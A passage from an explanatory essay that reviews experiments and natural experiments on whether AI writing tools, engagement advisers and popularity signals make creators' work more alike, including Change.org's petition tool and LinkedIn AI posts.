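AI's influence was strongest at the start. Most writers with access to the chatbot asked it for a complete draft (91% in the story trial, 83% in the pitch trial), and those first drafts were very similar to one another. Many of the stories opened with "I woke up". But few people submitted a draft unchanged. In the story trial, even the writers aiming for quality had removed roughly 70% to 80% of the drafts' extra similarity by the end, on most of the embedding measures. In the pitch trial, quality writers removed between a third and three fifths, and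 originality writers removed about 70% to 85%.

The finished texts were still more alike than those of people writing alone. Across the two trials and both kinds of reward, the difference was statistically significant in 19 of 28 comparisons based on embeddings.

The originality reward reduced it. On one measure in the pitch trial, AI raised the average similarity between texts by 0.117 among the quality writers and by 0.030 among the originality writers, so the reward offset

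(0.117 − 0.030) / 0.117 = 74%

of the AI's effect. Four general-purpose embedding measures put the share between 66% and 79%. Two measures designed to capture style gave only 8% and 28%, and for both the true figure could be zero. Writers who wanted to be original seem to have found different things to say about the camera while saying them in much the same voice. That fits the guess that advisers make creators converge in form more than in subject.

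In the story trial, estimates of how much lost diversity originality pay recovered ranged from 11% to 43%, with margins of error so wide that the pay may have had no effect. The trial was half the size of the camera-pitch trial, and its open-ended task had already let writers paid for quality recover most of the lost diversity. The evidence that originality pay recovers much of the diversity therefore comes from the camera pitches.

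Most of the recovery seems to have come from people's own editing. In the pitch trial, 87% of the phrases in the typical quality writer's text matched something the chatbot had written, compared with 67% for the typical originality writer. In the story trial, originality writers spent up to 50% more time composing their prompts but got no matching increase in variety. People who were more used to writing with AI kept more of its text, and their work was more alike. Because writers chose how much AI text to keep, these comparisons can't prove that keeping less of it caused the variety.

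Pitches in the originality group got slightly lower grades for technical quality from another AI model, GPT-6 Luna. But among pitches with the same grade, those in the originality group were still more varied, so worse writing doesn't fully explain the extra variety.

Raghavan's earlier model predicted that competition would push people toward different answers, and these trials tested that prediction with human participants. But the originality bonus was both a reward for being different and a contest with few winners, and the results can't show which of these mattered. Platforms pay for views, so a YouTuber whose video is unlike everyone else's earns more only if viewers prefer it. The pitch trial therefore probably shows what a platform could achieve by rewarding originality directly, and overstates what its present incentives achieve.

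### Who does which part of the work

The trials leave open which contributions from people preserve variety. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) split story writing into six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo did each step and passed the result on. The 333 participants and the AI produced 427 story versions.

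Chains made up entirely of people scored 0.53 for diversity, and chains made up entirely of AI scored 0.19. Readers who didn't know the source rated the AI stories as more creative, at 5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.35. The researchers then gave people a single job in an otherwise automated chain. The diversity of the final stories was

- 0.40 when people did the revising,
- 0.36 when they wrote the plan,
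- 0.28 when they wrote the draft, and
- 0.21 when they reviewed the draft, which was no better than leaving them out.

The reviewers did not add variety because the AI that revised the story mostly ignored their comments. When AI revised, it tended to reword the existing text, while people cut or transformed parts of the plot. More of a person's plan survived than of a person's draft because later AI steps kept the plan's main events. No later step could undo the revisers' changes, but their stories had the lowest average creativity rating of the four.

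The reviser's role is closest to a creator's, since the reviser reads the AI's notes and decides what to do. But those revisers were working on an AI's draft. In YouTube's feedback on unpublished videos, AI is the reviewer and a person does the rest, which Li and colleagues didn't test. If creators ignore notes as readily as the AI revisers did, such feedback will have little effect on variety. People may be more likely to follow the notes, particularly when they come with data about what kept viewers watching.

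### How the loss grows with adoption

Experiments usually compare a group in which everyone has AI with a group in which nobody does, but on a platform only some creators use the adviser. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens in such mixed groups.

The researchers recruited 2,250 people. Some proposed imaginative hypotheses, for example about why the stars might be disappearing one by one, and others wrote very short stories around three given words. The researchers varied which parts of the work an AI model did, and collected about 50 answers for each task and each way of dividing the work.

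Collective diversity is an average over pairs of works. If a share *x* of creators use the AI, the chance that both works in a random pair come from people working alone is (1 − x)², the chance that both come from AI users is x², and the chance of one of each is 2x(1 − x). So

D(x) = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × B,

where H is the diversity of unaided works, A is the diversity of assisted works, and B is the average difference between an unaided work and an assisted one. Suppose that H is 1.0, A is 0.6 and B is 0.85.

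| Share of creators using AI | Pairs with no AI | Pairs with one AI work | Pairs with two AI works | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.60 |

At 10% adoption, diversity has fallen by 3%, compared with 40% at full adoption. The loss speeds up as more creators join because two assisted works are the most similar kind of pair, and such pairs are rare until adoption is high. With the measure that Nguyen and colleagues use, B can never be smaller than the average of H and A, so diversity always falls at a steady or increasing rate as adoption rises. A platform that tests an adviser on a tenth of its creators will therefore see at most a tenth of the eventual loss, and often less.

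The figures apply to real platforms only if people who choose to use AI produce work like that of people told to use it. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by letting some participants decide for themselves whether to use AI. When half of them chose to submit the AI's answer unchanged, diversity was 0.84 of the level for people working alone, and the formula had predicted 0.83. When 53% chose to edit an AI draft, diversity was 0.94 of that level, compared with a prediction of 0.91. The formula was less accurate for quality, which it overestimated in every case.

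The formula also assumes that people who use AI don't affect those who work without it. On YouTube, creators watch one another's videos, and some who never use the adviser will copy those who do. H would then fall as adoption rose, and the loss would be larger than the formula predicts.

The effect depends as much on how heavily creators use an adviser as on how many use it. In an extended version of the formula, Nguyen and colleagues treat a fraction of the assisted works as if the AI alone had made them, and the rest as if people had. Under this formula, if all creators use an adviser that determines half of their work, the effect is the same as if half of them used one that determined everything. This version predicted the diversity of arrangements that weren't used to fit it with about half the error of a formula based on adoption alone. To estimate the effect of YouTube's AI tools, an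 outsider would therefore need to know how much channels rely on them, as well as YouTube's count of the channels that use them.

### When AI ideas add variety

Some experiments have found that AI suggestions make people's ideas more varied. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues asked more than 800 people from over 40 countries to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire or a shoe. Each participant first saw a few example ideas. In some groups, all the examples came from earlier participants in the same group, and in others, ChatGPT wrote a few or many of them.

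Seeing many AI ideas made participants' ideas more different from one another, and diversity grew faster as each group's answers became examples for the next participants. Seeing a few AI ideas had no such effect. Participants' ideas did not become more creative in either case, according to a scoring model that closely matches human judgments. Labeling the AI ideas as AI-generated made no overall difference.

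Nguyen and colleagues' formula may explain part of this. When the first few creators take up AI, nearly all the new pairs consist of one assisted and one unaided work, so diversity rises at first if assisted works differ from unaided ones more than unaided ones differ from each other (B greater than H). If H stays at 1.0 and A at 0.6 but B rises from 0.85 to 1.1, diversity peaks at about 1.02 when a sixth of creators use AI, returns to 1.0 at a third, and still falls to 0.6 when everybody does.

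This kind of increase is not very reassuring, because AI works can be far from human works by forming a tight cluster of their own, as the first drafts in Jo and Raghavan's trials did. Adding a few works from that cluster to a varied catalogue raises the average distance between works, but as the cluster grows, it makes up most of the catalogue. The average distance also stayed fairly high in Lin and colleagues' simulations when only two kinds of work were left.

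In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, though, everyone in the high-exposure groups saw AI ideas. The formula can explain the result only if some of those people built on an AI idea while others built on human examples or started from scratch. That is plausible, because each person saw a mixture. One test would be to sort the answers by whether they followed an AI example, and check whether the two sets were further apart than the human ideas were from each other.

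A second explanation is that assisted work can be more varied than unaided work (A is greater than H), in which case more adoption is always better. Nguyen and colleagues found that when the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the answers, hypotheses were more diverse than those of people working alone, even when everyone used the AI. When two thirds of participants chose to take the AI's ideas, diversity was 1.05 times the human level. For short stories, the same arrangement left diversity slightly below the human level.

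The comparison group in the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues may matter too. Those participants saw the latest ideas from earlier participants, which could have made their answers more alike, while the AI ideas came from outside that group. The unaided writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment saw no examples, and there the AI reduced variety. Creators who already watch one another closely are more like Ashkinaze and colleagues' comparison group. An adviser could add variety to their work if its suggestions came from outside their circle, but not if it recycled recent hits.

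In both experiments that found an increase in diversity, people did the writing themselves. Nguyen and colleagues found lower diversity in both kinds of task when people supplied ideas and the AI wrote the answer. On this evidence, an adviser that only proposes a topic is less likely to reduce diversity than one that also writes the script.

### Whether different models help

If sharing one model makes creators' work alike, using different models might help. Nguyen and colleagues tested a mixture in which each person got help from one of five models, which was also told to adopt a persona, such as a crime-novel enthusiast from Washington, D.C. When people simply submitted the AI's answer, the mixture raised diversity by 0.44 of the human level for hypotheses and 0.46 for stories. More than half of the gain came from the personas, which any single company could add to its own model. When people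 wrote from AI ideas, the mixture changed diversity little, by −0.02 for hypotheses and +0.08 for stories.

In a separate check, three people sorted sets of 20 hypotheses into groups that expressed the same idea. Sets from people working alone averaged 7.5 groups, sets from one model averaged 1.8, and sets from ten models with personas averaged 7.2. The automatic diversity measure that Nguyen and colleagues use ranked the sets in nearly the same order as the human sorters, which gives some support to the rest of their results.

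The benefit from switching models could shrink, because the strongest models have become more alike. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, asked 18 models from 11 companies to pick the most important sentences in 120 web pages. They compared these choices with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. On a typical page, where each reader or model picked 14 of 70 sentences, two readers shared about 4. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival companies, shared almost 9.

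Some of that overlap arises because readers and models both favor sentences in certain positions or of a certain length. After correcting for this, Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that the typical pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did. The smallest models agreed with one another about as much as readers did, and the largest agreed about four times as much. Two models from 2026 agreed much more than two from 2024. The low agreement among small models may help explain why switching models worked so well in Raghavan's word game, which used six small models.

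The task was only to choose sentences, and two models that agree on what matters in an article could still propose different videos. But an adviser makes a similar judgment when it decides which ideas to show a creator. If the leading models rank ideas alike, a creator who switches from one to another may get much the same list.

### After the AI is gone

An adviser would do more lasting harm if creators kept making similar work after they stopped using it, but the evidence on this is thin. According to Nguyen and colleagues, *Creative Scar without Generative AI* (2026), by Zhou, Liu and others, reported that people's work stayed more alike after the researchers withdrew the AI. The paper's subtitle goes further, describing similarity as continuing to rise while individual creativity fails to last.

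Padmakumar and He found that, within a single essay, the phrases people typed themselves were as varied as those in essays written without AI. But their experiment was not designed to detect a lasting effect. Each person wrote with and without AI in random order, so any habits carried over from the AI essays would have made the solo essays more alike too, hiding part of the difference. Jo and Raghavan's writers took part in a single session.

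If the effect lasts, the share of creators in the formula should include everyone whose habits the adviser has shaped, including people who no longer use it. That share could keep rising even if the number of current users leveled off.

### What chat models leave out

None of these experiments used an adviser tuned to engagement. The models had no data on which stories or videos had held an audience's attention, and no channel history, so the experiments can't show whether an engagement adviser would make creative work more or less alike than a chatbot does.

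These experiments also gave every participant the same task, such as writing about the same camera or the same vanishing stars. The results therefore show how much work converges among creators who cover one subject, such as the ten bread channels, but not whether an adviser would turn a bicycle channel into a bread channel. And because each participant had to submit something, the experiments could not count the people who publish only because an AI helped them start.

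The texts were also short, and nobody's income depended on them. A creator who spends a week on a video has more time to revise an AI's suggestion than someone with nine minutes to write a camera pitch, but also more to lose by ignoring it. Most importantly, the writers had no information about how earlier work had done with an audience, which is the main thing YouTube's Inspiration tab adds to an ordinary chatbot.

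## Experiments that show creators what has been popular

Researchers have also run experiments without AI that show creators how well earlier works did. In the laboratory, this popularity signal made people's work more alike. In two field experiments, creators' own work won recognition. Creators then moved closer to the work that had succeeded in one experiment and further away from it in the other.

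### A laboratory market for pictures

In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked 1,008 people to edit black-and-white pictures made of 16 by 16 squares. Each person saw up to 12 of the newest pictures in a market, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 of its squares, and added the result to the market for the next person. The researchers ran 128 separate markets for 60 rounds each, which produced 7,680 pictures.

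In half of the markets, participants saw how many times earlier participants had picked each picture. Each of these markets was paired with one that started from the same picture but showed no counts. All participants tried to make a picture that later participants would pick. A popular picture was a proven starting point, but a new version of it would have to compete with many similar ones.

Markets that showed counts were less diverse on all three measures: the share of squares that differed between two pictures, the distance between their embeddings, and how distantly related they were by descent. These markets also took longer to move away from their early pictures.

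Success was also more unequal in the markets with counts. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every picture gets the same number of picks and approaches 1 if a single picture gets them all, was 0.69 in those markets and 0.61 in the others. Even if people chose at random from 12 pictures, about 35% of pictures would never get a pick and the coefficient would be about 0.5. The gap of 0.08 is therefore large compared with the roughly 0.11 by which the markets without counts exceeded that chance level.

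Gautheron and colleagues fitted a statistical model to people's choices. In both kinds of market, roughly half of the choices depended on the picture itself, such as its appeal or how easy it looked to improve. Most of the remaining choices looked random when people saw no counts, but many went to one of the most popular pictures when counts were shown. The counts therefore seem to have changed arbitrary choices more than considered ones. Arbitrary choices are useful to a market, though, because they give unpopular pictures a chance to have descendants.

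Few participants had to follow popularity to produce this effect. The researchers classified half of the participants' descriptions of how they had chosen. Among those who had seen counts, only about 18% mainly cited popularity and past success.

People who saw counts also changed fewer squares and altered the picture's meaning less. Another 372 people sorted the edits into types. The table compares the odds of three of these types with and without counts, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

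| Type of edit | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the picture into something different | 0.84 | 0.73–0.96 |
| Extending a pattern already in the picture | 1.18 | 1.02–1.36 |
| Removing a feature | 0.82 | 0.66–1.00 |

These effects are modest. If 30% of edits made without counts turned the picture into something different, about 26% of edits made with counts would do so. But each picture is the starting point for later ones, so small differences can add up over 60 rounds.

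Gautheron and colleagues compare the extension of patterns to runaway selection in biology, in which a trait and the preference for it reinforce each other until the trait becomes exaggerated. An equivalent on YouTube would be startled faces that fill more of the thumbnail each year because thumbnails with large faces did well the year before.

The researchers call the link between seeing counts and cautious editing an association. People who saw counts started from different pictures than those who didn't, and a popular picture may give editors less reason to make drastic changes. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to give both groups the same picture to edit.

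### A possible late recovery in quality

Another 486 people rated the pictures for appeal, aesthetics and creativity. In the first 48 rounds, pictures from markets with counts scored lower for aesthetics and creativity, but about the same for appeal. In the last 12 rounds, the gap narrowed and may have reversed, but the apparent advantage for markets with counts could be due to chance (p = 0.14 for both appeal and aesthetics).

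Gautheron and colleagues offer a simple model of why a reversal might happen. Suppose a picture has 100 features, each either right or wrong. If only 20 are right, changing one at random improves the picture 80% of the time, so people who make many changes progress faster. If 90 are right, a random change makes the picture worse 90% of the time, so people who make few changes do better. Popularity counts could therefore slow improvement at first and later protect good pictures from bad edits.

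If this is correct, a popularity signal does the most harm in a young genre, where nobody has yet found a good formula, and may help creators in an older genre refine a formula that already works. Platforms would then have trouble noticing the harm, because they have the most data about their established genres.

### How far the laboratory result carries

Participants faced some of the pressure that creators face, since they were trying to make something others would choose. But the counts recorded picks by other makers, not by an audience, and participants never learned how their own pictures did. Gautheron and colleagues mention earlier studies that found no sign of popularity bias on Twitter, and suggest that such bias could arise on platforms where creators have more at stake.

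The researchers measured diversity within each market, so the results do not show that popularity counts make separate markets more alike. The counts might even keep markets different, because markets with counts stayed close to their starting pictures for longer, and different pairs of markets started with different ones. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reaches a compatible conclusion in its title, and draws on the Music Lab experiment, in which separate groups of listeners who saw one another's choices made different songs into hits.

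On YouTube, this pattern would make bread channels more alike but not more like bicycle channels, unless an adviser gave both the same advice.

### Awards on Reddit

Reddit, a discussion site divided into forums, once let users buy one another an award called Gold. In *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* (2022), Burtch, He and colleagues bought Gold and gave it anonymously to 905 users' posts, chosen at random, over two months. The recipients posted creative writing in a novel-writing forum, according to the Bauer College of Business article *How Do We Manage the Crowd?* (2021).

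The awards led people to write more. *Peer Awards Increase User Content Generation but Reduce Content Novelty* (Burtch, He and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports that recipients were 6.6% more likely to post again and that their posts were about 40% longer. Their new posts were also more similar to their own past writing, especially the post that had won the award. *Peer Recognition Increases Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty*, another early account of the study, reports this similarity on three measures, including one based on embeddings.

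In 2019 the researchers called awards a "double-edged sword" because the extra writing was less novel. In the published paper they reach a more positive conclusion, because newcomers responded most strongly to the awards and generally write more novel work than established members. Although each recipient became more repetitive, the forum gained more writing unlike what it already had.

### A place on the front page

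In *Novelty in Content Creation*, Huang, Kaul and Narayanan (2023) randomly varied which creators on a social network for digital art got recognition and attention. They used machine learning to turn the images into features they could compare. Recognized creators then made work that was less like the recognized piece and less like their own earlier work. The result held when the researchers classified the images in other ways.

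The images probably come from an experiment on Behance, Adobe's site for artists' portfolios. Huang and Narayanan (2020) described the experiment in *Effects of Attention and Recognition on Engagement, Content Creation and Sharing* and said they hoped to analyze its images next. Behance's curators had approved 8,921 projects by 3,625 creators for the front page. The researchers randomly picked 658 of these creators. In August and September 2015, they featured one project from each of 329 creators and held back one from each of the other 329 until later.

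A featured project appeared on the front page and got a permanent badge, and the creator's followers received a notice. In the first week, creators' views rose by 43% and their likes by 66%. They also published about twice as many projects as usual, but this increase had disappeared by the second week. Because artists on Behance publish rarely, doubling their output meant only about one extra project that week for every seven featured creators.

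Some of that extra work could have been old pieces that creators had not yet published, which may well include unusual ones. Huang and Narayanan argue against this because featured creators spent about 28% more time in Adobe's design software that week and did not publish less afterward. But the software figures cover only 138 creators, and the increase was borderline statistically significant.

### Why the field experiments disagree

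One of the experiments involved text and the other images, and audiences may want different things from each. *Sameness Entices, but Novelty Enchants in Fanfiction Online* (2019) found that stories with more unusual vocabulary tended to get fewer views, bookmarks and likes, although stories on very unusual topics did somewhat better. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (2026) found that more novel images got more likes in contests where people remix one another's AI-generated pictures. Paying attention to audiences might therefore make writers more conventional and artists more original.

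In the laboratory markets, popularity counts made participants less adventurous in the images they created. The remix contests suggest a reason. Novel images got more likes, but other people were less likely to build on them, and over time the pictures converged on a few themes, such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture. The laboratory counts recorded how often people had built on a picture, not how much they liked it, so a very original image could get many likes but a low count, just as different thumbnails can win on clicks and on watch time. The contest evidence is weaker than an experiment because nobody randomly assigned novelty to the images, and the statistical model explained only about 9% of the variation in remixing.

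The way researchers measure similarity in text may also matter. If an award encouraged a writer to post the next chapter of a story, the new chapter would share characters, places and vocabulary with the previous one. A computer would score the two as very similar, although a reader wouldn't call the new chapter a copy. A second set of pictures doesn't usually depend on the first in this way.

A more promising explanation is that Gold gave creators evidence that a particular post had worked, while being featured on Behance brought them an audience. Burtch notes that Gold recipients did not know who gave it, why, or whether that person's opinion was typical, so writing something similar was a reasonable response. On Behance, Huang and Narayanan found that being featured had no separate effect on how much creators published once they accounted for the extra views and likes. Creators who have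 just gained followers may feel freer to try something else, though the analysis measured how much they published, not how novel it was.

Evidence from the Grammys offers some support for this idea. Negro, Kovács and Carroll (2022), in *What's Next?*, found that artists who won a Grammy later released albums less like other artists' work, while nominees who lost became more like other artists. But Grammys are not awarded at random, so winners may already have been more independent than losers.

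The creators also differed, since every artist in the Behance experiment had made something that professional curators admired, whereas the Reddit awards affected newcomers most. A newcomer with one success knows only one thing that works, while an artist with a good portfolio knows several and may gain more from showing range than from adding another piece in the same style.

A newer experiment casts some doubt on how widely the Reddit result applies. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) randomly gave awards worth a dollar to posts and comments in general-interest forums, using 2,442 contributions. The awards did not lead people to write more over the next 12 hours. Those forums were for advice and information, not fiction. The award was also not Gold, which Reddit dropped in September 2023 before bringing back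 other awards in May 2024 (*Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, 2024). The different result could be due to the award, the forums or the short time window.

### Different from what?

Both field experiments compared creators' new work with their own earlier work, so the choice of comparison does not explain why the results disagree. But it does limit what they imply about homogenization. Suppose one illustrator draws castles, another draws robots, and both try steampunk airships after a spell on the front page. Each illustrator's work is now more novel compared with their own past work, but the two illustrators' work is more alike.

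An artist's work can also become more conventional without changing much. Behavioral Scientist's *How Winning (or Losing) a Grammy Changes the Music Artists Make* describes the guitarist Charlie Byrd, whose album *Jazz Samba* scored 1.27 for its distance from other jazz albums. Over the next twelve years Byrd kept the same mixture of classical and bossa nova guitar, but his records scored only 0.3 to 0.4 because the mixture had become much more common in American jazz.

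Of the three experiments, only the laboratory one has a main result about how alike different people's work is, and it found that the work became more alike. The Reddit writers became more repetitive, which could even have kept the forum varied if they started out different and each stuck to their own style. The artists' work became more novel, but that would have added variety only if they did not all move toward the same new style.

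### What an adviser adds to the signal

The popularity data an adviser shows creators seems more like the counts in the laboratory experiments than a place on the front page. When YouTube's Inspiration tab shows a creator the views on other people's recent videos, it gives them evidence about what works but doesn't bring them a new audience. If artists on Behance became more adventurous because more people were looking at their work, the tab wouldn't encourage creators in the same way. The tab is also available every day, while the burst of activity on Behance lasted about a week.

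In the laboratory, the counts mainly affected choices that would otherwise have been arbitrary. This suggests that an adviser would most influence people who have no strong idea of their own. YouTube describes its AI as help for people facing a blank canvas, who may have no such idea. Without the advice, some of them would have tried something odd for no particular reason.

An adviser also tells people what to do about the signal. In the laboratory, participants had to guess why a picture was popular, and different guesses led to different edits. Suppose a hit baking video has four features that might explain its success: a fast opening, a family story, close-ups and a joke. If two creators each copy one feature at random, they copy the same one 25% of the time. Now suppose an adviser credits the family story, and each creator has a 50% chance of taking its word for it and otherwise copies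 at random. Each then copies the story 62.5% of the time and any other feature 12.5% of the time, so the chance that they copy the same feature is

0.625² + 3 × 0.125² = 0.44.

This can happen even if the adviser is wrong about why the video succeeded, because both creators may copy a feature that didn't matter.

Explaining why a video did well could also lead creators to copy less of it. A creator who knows only that a baking video did well may copy its subject, title and pacing, because any of them might have mattered. A creator who learns that viewers liked seeing the finished loaf first can borrow that idea and change everything else.

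Oda and colleagues tested a mild version of adding a reason to a signal by sending a short message with each award. Some messages praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, but recipients did not go on to write in a noticeably more analytical, emotional or moral way. However, only 545 people wrote enough text to measure, which left 50 to 68 in each group, and the messages gave compliments rather than instructions. A better test would add a third kind of market to the picture experiment, in which participants see the counts along with a suggestion about what to change.

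## Before-and-after studies of AI tools and platform rules

The experiments with writers covered short tasks that the researchers chose. On a real platform, people pick their own subjects and can ignore a tool they don't like. When a platform launches a tool in one country before another, or changes a rule for only some creators, researchers can compare the two groups afterward, which economists call a natural experiment. In the most informative one so far, an AI writing tool made people's petitions more alike.

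### A petition tool that reached Australia late

Change.org hosts petitions that people can sign and comment on. In 2023 it added an AI tool that turns a short description of a cause into a draft petition. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access on October 2, and Australia got it eleven weeks later. Before Change.org added the tool, the site worked much the same way in all four countries. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024, with Australia as the basis for estimating what would have happened without the tool.

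A difference-in-differences comparison measures how much more alike petitions became after the launch in the countries that got the tool, then subtracts the change over the same period in Australia, which did not get it. The subtraction is needed because petitions might have been growing more alike anyway, for instance as people took up ChatGPT. Australians may also always have written differently, so the method compares changes rather than levels. In this illustration, only the 0.240 and the final difference are real figures.

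| Average similarity between petitions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and Canada | 0.240 | 0.306 | +0.066 |
| Australia | 0.230 | 0.240 | +0.010 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +0.056 |

The method works only if, without the tool, similarity would have changed by about the same amount in every country. For example, the war between Israel and Hamas began five days after the launch, and a burst of petitions about it would make petitions more alike in any country. Subtracting the Australian change removes that effect only if the burst was about as large in Australia. The assumption looks reasonable here because the four countries had followed similar trends before the tool arrived, and the estimated effect was about 0.05 in each of the eleven weeks. The results also held when Corpus and colleagues added New Zealand and India to the comparison.

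To measure similarity, the researchers converted each petition into an embedding and averaged the similarity of every pair published in the same country and week. The score can run from −1 to 1. Access to the tool raised it by 0.056 (margin of error 0.007), or 23% of the earlier average of 0.240. Collective diversity, measured as 1 minus the average similarity, fell from 0.760 to 0.704, or by 7%. Both percentages describe the same change, so it helps to know which one a headline uses.

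Change.org petitions became more alike even though users were writing about whatever mattered to them. The experiments could not show this because they used shared tasks.

The score does not separate subject from style, but other changes suggest a shift in style. Before the launch, the most common verbs in petition titles were short, such as "stop" and "let". Afterward, "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent, and titles became less specific. A petition to save a library and one to fix a road junction can therefore sound more alike even though their causes are unrelated.

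Meanwhile, the typical petition grew by 54 words, or 49%, and its reading level rose by about a grade and a half. Its vocabulary also became more varied, so anyone judging petitions one at a time would have seen more variety.

Corpus and colleagues publicly registered their main analysis in advance but added the similarity measure later. Researchers who choose a measure after seeing the data have more chances to find a striking result. This effect is large and steady enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, though a second platform with a staggered launch would be a better check.

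### How much more alike petitions could become

The 0.056 rise probably understates the effect of full use of the tool. Corpus and colleagues built a detector for the tool's writing and estimated that the tool had produced more than half of the petitions by people with access. If the share was exactly half, only a quarter of all pairs consisted of two AI petitions. By the formula of Nguyen and colleagues, described in the section on writing experiments, the rise at full use must then be at least twice as large, or 0.11, with this measure of similarity. It would be about 0.22 if AI petitions resemble human ones no more than human ones resemble each other.

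This assumes that the people who used the tool would otherwise have written petitions much like everyone else's. But the question matters in practice because Change.org has been moving toward everyone using the tool. By early 2026, some visitors to its home page could no longer choose to start a petition without AI.

The Australian comparison also doesn't capture the effect of ChatGPT or other outside tools, since people could use them in all four countries. Before the launch, the detector found similar levels of outside AI use in Australia and elsewhere. The estimate is therefore the effect of building a tool into the platform, beyond any effect AI already had on petitions.

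### Better writing, no more support

The tool did not help petitions win support. Corpus and colleagues measured the share of petitions that got at least one comment within 30 days and the share that reached ten signatures. Both thresholds are low, but only 35% of petitions ever got a comment and 39% reached ten signatures. With access to the tool, the share that got a comment fell by 2.5 percentage points, though the margin of error included zero. The share that reached ten signatures did not improve.

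Poor writing does not explain this, because independent raters scored petitions from after the launch nearly a full standard deviation higher for both writing quality and persuasiveness. The tool also gave petitions features that had been associated with success before it existed, such as greater length and a richer vocabulary. Once the tool was available, those features and the quality scores predicted success less well, and some were now associated with failure.

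A likely reason is that length used to be a sign of commitment. Someone who wrote 160 words about a dangerous junction would probably also send the petition to every neighbor. When a tool writes the 160 words, readers and researchers can no longer infer much about the writer from them. Corpus and colleagues similarly suggest that people feel less ownership of a petition AI has drafted and so promote it less. They also suggest that the tool improved the wording but not the substance, or that readers suspected AI. They did not test any of these explanations.

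An adviser that learns from past hits has the same problem. If successful videos share a feature because devoted creators tend to include it, recommending the feature to everyone will make it more common without making their videos more successful.

The researchers also followed 4,611 people who wrote two petitions at least six months apart. The table compares their second petitions with their first. An odds ratio below 1 means the second petition was less likely to get a comment.

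| When the writer had access to the tool | Change in length | Odds ratio for a comment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| For neither petition | +6% | 0.83 | 0.65–1.05 |
| For the second only | +39% | 0.75 | 0.64–0.88 |
| For both | +7% | 0.66 | 0.50–0.89 |

The jump in length coincides with getting the tool, but the fall in comments does not. Second petitions did worse in all three groups, the intervals overlap, and the largest drop was among people who had the tool both times. This part of the study therefore offers little evidence that AI made a given writer's petitions less successful. It does show that the change in length was not simply due to different people arriving on the site.

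The tool doesn't seem to have brought in new people, either. Corpus and colleagues forecast how many people would have written petitions without it, and the actual numbers fell within the forecast range. This doesn't support the "blank canvas" argument that advisers add work to the catalogue. Petitions may be a poor test of that argument, since people seldom write one unless they already have a cause, and the site doesn't pay them to publish more.

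### Why LinkedIn users have a reason to use AI

On LinkedIn, posts with more AI writing seem to get more attention, which may give creators a reason to keep using AI. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, studied 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words, published between June 2025 and February 2026. They used a detector that scores text from 0 (human writing) to 1 (AI writing) and compared posts by the same author.

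When an author's post scored 0.1 higher than their others, it got 1.5% more reactions and comments. The typical post had 66 reactions and 5 comments, so this is about one extra response. Engagement per post rose 5.6% for authors whose scores rose by at least 0.1 between the first and second halves of their posting history, and fell 6.4% for those whose scores dropped by at least as much.

Wu and colleagues then looked for features that might explain the association between AI use and engagement. They attributed 60% of it to the greater length of AI-assisted posts, 34% to their having fewer links, and 5% to requests to comment, share or follow. After they adjusted for these and other features, posts written with AI did about as well as those written without it. An author could apparently get most of the benefit by writing longer posts and leaving out links.

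As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the study can't show that AI caused the gain. It compares authors only with themselves, which removes differences between people but not between the occasions on which they post. Someone sharing an article with a short comment has little need for AI, but the same person may use it to write a long reflection on losing a job, which would probably have drawn more responses even without AI.

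The detector gave LinkedIn posts written before ChatGPT existed an average score of 0.39, compared with 0.50 for the recent ones. A difference of 0.1 between two posts by the same author could reflect a more formal style as easily as the use of AI.

Wu and colleagues also did not test whether posts had become more alike. They found that AI-assisted posts share some features. If everyone adopted those features, posts would become more alike in length and format but could still cover a wider range of subjects than before. The heaviest AI users wrote less about politics than the lightest users (1.6% of posts against 5.9%) and more about work and employment (18.9% against 12.3%), though those differences may only reflect who uses AI.

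The study does suggest a motive for using AI. Writers who believe it brings them more attention will use it regardless of its effect on the site's variety. The gain may also shrink as others do the same. A long post does well partly by comparison with the posts around it, and readers have no more time when every post gets longer. On Change.org, the tool made petitions longer across whole countries at once, and support did not rise overall.

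### What platforms measure when they launch a tool

Other studies of AI tools on platforms have focused on whether the tools increase viewing or output. The largest, *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), is a randomized trial, which gives it an advantage over the studies of Change.org and LinkedIn. The researchers worked with an Asian short-video platform that has more than 300 million daily users. In July and August 2023, the platform gave about 1.02 million randomly chosen video makers an AI tool that suggested a title for each video they uploaded. A group of the same size got no suggestions.

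Access to the tool raised the number of times people watched a video by 1.6% and total watch time by 0.9%. For videos whose makers posted the suggested title unchanged because they had the tool, the gains were 7.1% and 4.1%. Most of the benefit came from videos that would otherwise have had no title. Access raised the share of videos with a title from 59% to about 83%, and the titles helped the recommender match each video with viewers who would like it.

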